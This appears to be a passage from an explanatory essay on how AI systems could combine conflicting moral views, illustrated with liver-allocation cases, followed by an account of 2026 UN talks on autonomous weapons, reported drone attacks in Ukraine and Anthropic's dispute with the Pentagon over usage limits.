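The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must place X above Y. Second, how the group ranks X against Y must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no single person's ranking may always prevail.

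Scoring methods avoid cycles by giving up the second condition. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options, which could be five patients. Half the voters rank them P, Q, R, S, T, and the other half S, T, P, Q, R. If a first place earns four points, a second place three and so on, P beats S by six points to five (counting each half as one voter). If Q and R die before the liver arrives, a first place earns two points and a second place one, so S beats P by three to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about P and S. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their own system avoids such reversals, because it works from one set of average weights. But an average always produces a ranking, even from voters whose majorities form a cycle, so anyone who sees only the ranking cannot tell how divided the voters were.

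### Who votes, and what a majority proves

Countries in the Moral Machine's comparison had between 101 and 448,125 participants each. A worldwide vote based on these data would give one country more than 4,000 times as many votes as another. Such a sample may be unsuitable for governing people even if it is good enough for studying how they think. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Awad had described the survey's purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two colleagues also worked on the proposal to automate decisions with it.

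Noothigattu and some of his colleagues later helped a Pittsburgh charity choose where to send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and had to live with the results. Choosing voters is harder when the decision is who gets a donated liver. The patients have the most at stake, but a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old on the waiting list each have an interest in how much age counts. Doctors know more, but experts can have different values from the public that pays for the hospital, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) observe in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*.

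One argument for trusting a majority also goes back to Condorcet. If a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a 55% chance of finding it, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, perhaps because they share a prejudice, the majority will be wrong about 84% of the time, and adding voters makes it wrong more often. The argument therefore holds only when voters' mistakes are not widely shared.

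Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose "artificial improved democracy", which corrects people's moral judgments before combining them. Researchers would ask people which features of a patient should not matter, remove those features, and measure how judgments change when people get more information or a simpler description. An AI system could then predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. Doctors would treat its verdicts as evidence, not as the definition of what is right.

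This would help with errors that people agree are errors. But the participants disagreed about whether a patient's dependants, criminal record or mental health should count. Someone who thinks dependants are irrelevant will see a preference for parents as a bias to remove, while others will see it as correct. Whoever decides what to correct would be taking sides in the disagreement that the vote was supposed to settle.

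A vote can be a fair way to choose when nobody can show who is right, because it gives each person an equal say. This gives the losers a good reason to accept the result if they have some chance of winning next time, but a weaker one if the same small group loses every time and its members die as a result.

### Uncertain about the theory itself

So far each voter has been sure of a standard. A conscientious official may instead be unsure which standard is correct, and this moral uncertainty calls for a different method. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that where theories' values are comparable, she should treat it much like uncertainty about facts and maximise expected choiceworthiness:

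EC(a) = Σᵢ p(Tᵢ) × Vᵢ(a)

Here p(Tᵢ) is how likely she thinks theory Tᵢ is to be correct (her credence in it), and Vᵢ(a) is the value of act a according to that theory. She multiplies the two for each theory and adds up the results.

Ada, Ben and Cleo could all use the same liver. The official thinks two theories are equally likely to be right. One gives the liver to the person who would gain the most years over a lifetime (Ada), and the other gives it to the person who would die soonest without it (Cleo). Under each theory, she scores the best choice 1 and the worst 0, and places Ben in between according to his figures.

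| | Life-years (credence 0.5) | Need (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Cleo | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Ben wins because he is a reasonable second choice on both theories, although neither puts him first. If she followed only the theory she finds most plausible, she would never choose him.

The result depends on putting both theories on the same scale from 0 to 1, which assumes that the worst mistake is equally serious under each. If a mistake about need matters twice as much as a mistake about years, the values in the need column double and Cleo wins, while Ada wins if the reverse is true. The official's credences are the same in all three calculations, and neither theory contains an exchange rate between a year of life and a unit of need. Theories with absolute prohibitions are even harder to compare, because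 if a forbidden killing is infinitely bad under one of them, even a tiny credence in that theory outweighs everything else.

Philosophers have proposed ways of standardising the scales, such as making the values vary equally widely under each theory. These methods treat theories evenhandedly, but supporters of a theory on which nearly every choice is momentous might object that they understate what is at stake.

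Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person could instead imagine a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain before they vote. When there are many livers to allocate, delegates who want to save the most years of life might let the most desperate patients go first in some cases in return for priority for the young in others. This needs no common unit of value, since each delegate only has to know which deals they prefer. But the bargain depends on the parliament's rules, including what happens when talks fail, and someone has to choose those rules too. In a later version by Toby Newberry and Ord, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small group of delegates has something to bargain with.

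Both methods tell one person how to act on her own doubts. Suppose a second official is 90% confident in life-years and a third is 90% confident in need. With the values in the table, the second official gives the liver to Ada and the third gives it to Cleo. They could average their credences, but averaging would be another vote, and they would have to decide whose credences to include. A patient who is certain that need comes first also has no reason to accept a rule based on an official's doubts. Still, officials who admit some doubt may find it easier to accept a compromise, such as giving the liver to Ben.

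### Agreeing for different reasons

People may not need to agree on which moral theory is true to set one standard. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that free people will always hold different but reasonable religious and moral views. He hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which each group supports the same principles of justice for its own reasons. He contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only while no side is strong enough to break it.

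People with different ethical views could plausibly agree on a rule against considering patients' wealth. A utilitarian may support it because people would otherwise stop trusting hospitals, a Kantian because it respects equal dignity, and a Christian because all are equal before God. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that the vast majority of their participants wanted to exclude wealth, race, gender, religion and political beliefs from decisions about who gets a kidney. Almost all wanted to count urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success. The participants substantially agreed on which facts are relevant, but that doesn't settle how many months on the waiting list are worth a 10% better chance of success.

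In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that judges often agree on the result of a particular case, or on a modest rule, without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two members of a triage committee might both refuse a ventilator to a patient who will die within hours, one because it would save nobody and the other because it would prolong suffering. Sunstein thought that leaving deep theories out of decisions shows respect for people who hold different ones and makes it easier to change course later.

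A program needs a rule before a case arises, whereas judges can decide each case as it comes. Suppose the committee agrees on how to decide 100 cases and an engineer fits a rule to them. Many different rules will fit all 100 but give different answers for a new patient whose ventilator would both save her life and prolong her suffering. To pick one of these rules, the engineer has to choose between reasons that the committee had agreed to leave out. One remedy is for the software to flag cases unlike those the committee considered and return them to people, if there is time.

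Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He considered an overlapping consensus on human rights, principles that people would choose without knowing their own position in society, and democratic methods of combining views. Human rights rule out many choices, such as letting patients of one race die first, but they don't determine whether Anna or Ben should get the only ventilator, since both have a right to life.

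### Talking before voting

People may also change their views when they hear each other's reasons. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age, in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose one through a simulated election. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

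Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms. This modest effect shows that a machine can help people find words they accept, but people can accept the same words and mean different things by them. A statement that a hospital should "balance survival with fairness" might please everybody in the group but be useless to the programmer. The machine also needed a voting method to choose between drafts, so deliberation did not remove the need for aggregation.

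Discussion has produced usable triage rules, but careful processes in the same country have reached different standards. Lee Daugherty Biddison and colleagues held public forums in Maryland on who should get scarce ventilators. Their 2019 framework ranks patients by their chances of short-term and longer-term survival. New York's task force had also consulted the public but chose short-term survival alone.

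AI companies have tried drafting general principles with the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. It showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's own rules and was about as capable. They left out proposals that divided the participants, including one to put the common good before individual rights and another to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Leaving these out is sensible for a general chatbot, which can often avoid taking sides, but a triage system needs a rule even for the question that divides people.

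In August 2025 OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Their views mostly matched the company's existing rules. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the rules, but it decided which changes to accept. Anthropic itself wrote the constitution it published for its models in January 2026. In it, the company asks the models to remain uncertain between ethical views and to look for terms that many different people could accept. This resembles Gabriel's aim, except that the company judges what others could accept without asking them.

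### Different standards for different communities

People who still disagree after discussion may not need to share a standard. In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere reject the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree on one morality. They want each AI system to follow the norms of the community it serves, and they want communities to agree mainly on how to manage conflicts with one another.

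Applying different standards works well where one person's choice has little effect on others. A system that predicts what a patient would have wanted can use Catholic values for one patient and secular values for the next. Standards can also vary by territory. A car crossing the Rhine from France into Germany could change its crash rule at the border, just as drivers adjust to a new speed limit. But people who live in the same territory, and even on the same street, often disagree about ethics. Letting each owner choose the car's rule would be worse, because a pedestrian would then face whatever rule the approaching car's owner had chosen.

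Organs cross borders too. Eurotransplant allocates them among eight countries, which keep some of their own rules but give certain very urgent patients priority internationally. When patients in two countries need the same liver, separate national standards can't determine who gets it, so the countries need a common rule for that liver.

A transplant service can divide a year's supply of livers between standards. The UK already does something similar, using a draw to reserve about a tenth of offers for patients whom its liver score would neglect. The three groups in the voting cycle could agree to allocate a third of livers by life-years, a third by need and a third by lottery, with a random draw deciding which rule applies to each liver. For the liver that Ada, Ben and Cleo need, Ada would win under the first rule, Cleo under the second, and all three would have an equal chance under the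 third. Overall, Ada and Cleo would each have a 4 in 9 chance of receiving it, and Ben would have a 1 in 9 chance.

No group would lose every time, and nobody could control the result by choosing the order of the votes. But Ben, the best compromise in the official's calculation, would now have the worst chance. Ronald Dworkin objected to arrangements like this in *Law's Empire* (1986), calling them "checkerboard" laws. He thought a state should act on one coherent set of principles, and that compromising on a matter of justice in this way treats people differently for no reason that anyone believes in. A patient who loses because the draw selected an unfavorable rule that morning could make the same complaint. The service could answer that every patient faced the same draw, and that applying one group's standard to every liver would leave the other two groups with no say.

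## What have states agreed about weapons that choose their own targets?

Since 2014 diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new treaty would generally bind only the states that join it, whereas a transplant service can apply a compromise even to patients who object. The members differ in their enemies and arsenals as well as their values, so their talks are a hard test of whether parties who disagree can settle on one rule.

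### Three duties in an attack

The states in these talks agree that the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons. It imposes three main duties on people who plan or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The law also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

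Suppose a drone finds an enemy radar parked beside a workshop where eight people work. Its software identifies the radar correctly, so an attack would respect the principle of distinction. By day, there is a 50% chance that the eight are inside. If they are, a strike would give each of them a 50% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is two. After dark, the chance that they are inside falls to 10%, and the expected number of deaths falls to 0.4. If the army can wait and accept the risk that the radar will be moved, the principle of precaution favours waiting.

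Now suppose the drone can't wait, because friendly aircraft will come within range of the radar in an hour. Somebody has to decide whether two expected civilian deaths are excessive. The software might also estimate a 60% chance that the radar will bring down an aircraft with two people aboard, but comparing two expected civilian deaths with 1.2 expected crew deaths would not settle the question. Losing the aircraft might also mean losing a bridge or the battle, and the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a bridge would justify. One commander might accept up to three expected civilian deaths to destroy this radar, in which case the drone would attack, while another might accept only one, in which case it would hold fire. Better sensors might refine the estimate to 1.6 deaths, but they can't determine which limit is right. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done, which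 rules out extreme answers but still leaves a range.

A commander could set the limit before launch, and the Israeli officers who described Lavender reported a limit of this kind. But the value of destroying the radar depends on the rest of the battle. If the aircraft turn back while the drone is in the air, the radar matters much less, and the eight workers are in as much danger as before. Commanders could not relay this change to a drone out of radio contact. How long a weapon operates alone may therefore matter as much as how good its software is.

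### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that armed robots might follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers sometimes shoot at people they have not identified because they fear for their own lives. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is identified. It also does not act out of revenge, and it can record what it and the soldiers around it do. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would check each intended attack against the law and the army's orders and block any that failed.

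His view of people is not too harsh. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person.

The argument is strongest on crimes of anger and fear, and weaker on the rest of the law. A robot can hold fire in uncertain cases only if it detects the uncertainty, and trained classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence when they encounter things unlike their training data. Somebody would also have to choose the governor's limit for proportionality. The frightened infantryman may also be the wrong comparison. A remote drone pilot can use the same sensors as an autonomous drone and is also in no danger from the target, so the autonomous drone has to do better than that pilot, at least where the radio link works.

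Arkin's standard also applies to each attack rather than to the total harm to civilians. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilian deaths from mistakes rise by half. Still, Arkin's claim is empirical, and if it proved true for some kind of weapon, a complete ban on that weapon would lead to more civilian deaths.

### What the Red Cross wants

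The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting the law of war, thinks the existing rules need additions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes banning those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Under the proposal, armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles.

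The last limit depends on a distinction in the law of targeting between objects that remain military, such as tanks, and civilian objects that become lawful targets through their use but can later lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but only civilians by the time the weapon strikes. The limit would still allow defensive systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx, as long as they fire only at incoming missiles and other military objects.

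For the ban on targeting people, the ICRC's main legal reason is that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of killing civilians or people who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. (Arguments from dignity point the same way, but the paper does not depend on them.)

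One objection is that a tank's crew may also be trying to surrender when the drone arrives. The proposal would still allow that attack, because the drone is targeting the tank, not people. The ICRC can answer that a tank is easier to recognise than a person's intention to fight, so errors would be rarer. The ban on targeting people is harder to defend against Arkin, since it would also cover a future weapon that had proved more careful than soldiers. Its supporters have to argue that nobody could reliably establish in advance that a weapon would be more careful, or that a clear rule is better even if it rules out such a weapon, because armies would interpret a vaguer one to suit themselves.

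### Why the United States and Russia resist

The United States and Russia, among others, oppose a new binding treaty and argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. This position is respectable because the three duties apply to every weapon, including ones not yet invented. A ban based on current technology might also forbid more precise weapons developed later, and the states that signed it would be the ones least likely to abuse those weapons.

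The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records the Russian and American positions. Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The American delegate was less dismissive and wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies, with states voluntarily describing their practice to each other.

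At the same meeting, Austria's delegate called for legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches". That risk is the weak point in the American and Russian position. Existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons, but it sets no numerical limits on how unpredictable a drone may be, how long it may search or how large an area it may cover. If each army sets its own limits, often in secret, states that accept the same law can field very different weapons.

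### The text of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent 30 days in formal meetings on a text. The group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). Its meeting on 4 September 2026 ran past midnight, and it adopted its report early on the 5th, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

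In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the states had agreed on a non-binding text. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirms that the law of war applies and that some uses are prohibited. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. It also covers responsibility for what the weapons do, and testing and other ways to reduce risk.

Much of the effort went into describing these weapons. An earlier draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the final wording. Under that understanding, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. If officers pick out a particular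 enemy formation themselves, that formation counts as a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, the weapon falls under the description.

Other passages were cut. On the day before the meeting closed, In den Bosch explained why he had deleted a whole paragraph, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have made states' existing duties look optional. He therefore left the matter to future negotiations.

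More cuts followed in the final hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC had called the requirement of predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. According to In den Bosch, the text still required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The draft that the group started from that week already lacked the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objects, although earlier drafts had contained the limit.

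Türkiye's delegate then explained how the country interpreted the text whose consensus it would join. Türkiye takes "must" to describe duties that states already have, not to create new ones. It also does not read "control and human judgment" as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Austria accepted the same words as the basis for a treaty, so the two governments did not agree on whether they had made a rule.

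That means the September text has less substance than it appears to, but it still has some. A state that has accepted in writing that human judgment is necessary will find it harder to defend a weapon that doesn't allow for it. With a shared description, states can also spend less of their later disputes on what the word means and more on the weapons themselves.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

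By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. Anews reports the ICRC as saying that 163 states supported it. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a more cautious resolution, which called for work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. These resolutions show what governments are willing to support in public, but they are not binding.

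The convention's members met from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations. The conference ended on the morning of 21 November, after a night of talks, by instead giving the expert group 2027 and 2028 to spend "elaborating" an instrument, after which the group will recommend what legal form it should take. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

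| Mandate | What the experts were to do | With what |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | elaborate | possible measures |
| 2023 | consider and formulate | elements of an instrument |
| Proposed in 2026 | negotiate | binding rules |
| Agreed in 2026 | elaborate | an instrument, its legal force undecided |

The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) shows that the verb in the group's 2026 mandate was already in use five years earlier. The group may now draft a whole instrument, however, and not just a list of elements. Much of the daily work could be the same as in a negotiation, with delegates arguing over the wording of sentences.

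Supporters of a treaty lost a commitment that the talks would aim for binding rules. A mandate to negotiate such rules would not have forced any state to ratify them, but a government that blocked the text in 2028 would have had to explain why it had agreed to negotiate one. Under the actual mandate, it can say that it promised only to elaborate something, which could be a political declaration or a guide to good practice. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding instrument is still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, and the states have given themselves two years to decide whether they want one.

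### What one objection can do

The convention works by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single member formally objects. Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any agreement was therefore likely to be weak enough for every member to accept. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

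The rule also lets states veto procedural decisions. Russian objections caused several formal meetings to be cancelled during the conference week, and procedural disputes kept members from reviewing how well they apply the existing protocols. A year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, they had cut a three-day annual meeting to one day, and it lasted 31 minutes.

The consensus rule favours states that oppose new law, because if the talks produce nothing, autonomous weapons remain under existing law alone, which is what Washington and Moscow say they prefer. Russia can block any change Austria seeks simply by withholding its agreement. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the group and two other organisations complained before the conference that some states were "weaponizing" the rule.

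The case for the rule is that majority voting in the same talks could not have achieved much more. A treaty adopted over the objections of the United States and Russia would not bind them, and they are among the states whose weapons matter most. India, South Africa and South Korea want the talks to stay in a forum that includes the major military powers, although South Africa also wants negotiations.

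Supporters of a treaty could still leave the consensus-based talks and negotiate one elsewhere. Other states did this after consensus failed on earlier weapons, and concluded treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Campaigners credit the mine treaty with making the weapon disreputable even among states outside it, but in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving because they expected to need mines against Russia, which had never given them up. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main producers would face the same pressure. Stop Killer Robots has suggested negotiating in the UN General Assembly, according to an explainer by Anews. No single state could block a treaty there, but objectors could still refuse to join it.

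### Reported attacks in Ukraine

While diplomats were discussing which verbs to use, reports appeared that autonomous drones had already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article arguing for a treaty, describes two cases.

In 2024 a swarm of ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. He is in a position to know, but he also has a commercial reason to advertise what such drones can do. The deaths are easier to believe than the claim that no person chose the targets, which an outsider could check only with the drones' software and records.

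The other case is from July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A forensic examination found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. This report is the better supported of the two because it rests on physical evidence. That evidence shows that nobody was flying the drone at the end, but it is weaker on how the software chose where to go.

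Under the ICRC's proposal, the attack on the petrol station would have been illegal from the start, because a petrol station is not military by nature, even if an army fills its lorries there. Under the September text, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon if its operators had programmed it to find propane tanks. If they had picked out this station's tanks, they arguably chose the target themselves, and the drone might not count as an autonomous weapon.

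Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators had selected a category and not a victim. But gunners whose shell falls short do not intend the resulting deaths either. The law requires them to aim at a lawful target and take feasible precautions, and the same requirements can apply to people who launch a drone that may lose contact. His point about proof is more convincing, because investigators may never learn what a jammed drone detected if it sends nothing back. The September text no longer mentions traceability.

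Neither case shows how common such attacks are. Activists told the Associated Press that armies have used these drones a few times but not widely. Ukraine, which has the most urgent military reason to want them, was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

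### A supplier's limits

Without a treaty, a company that supplies the software may set a limit itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, won a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

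Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for either of the excluded uses, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems.

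Anthropic sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another statute, while it considered the case. As a result, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies during the litigation.

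The Pentagon has a serious argument about authority, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and an army can't plan around a supplier that may object in the middle of a war. But this is a reason to buy from another supplier, and hardly a reason to treat a supplier's refusal as a security threat. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how often its models fail, and people normally expect a manufacturer to say so if it believes its product is unsafe for a certain use.

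A contract is still an unreliable way to restrict a weapon, because the customer can find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the agreement barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy and can change it without asking OpenAI or other states.
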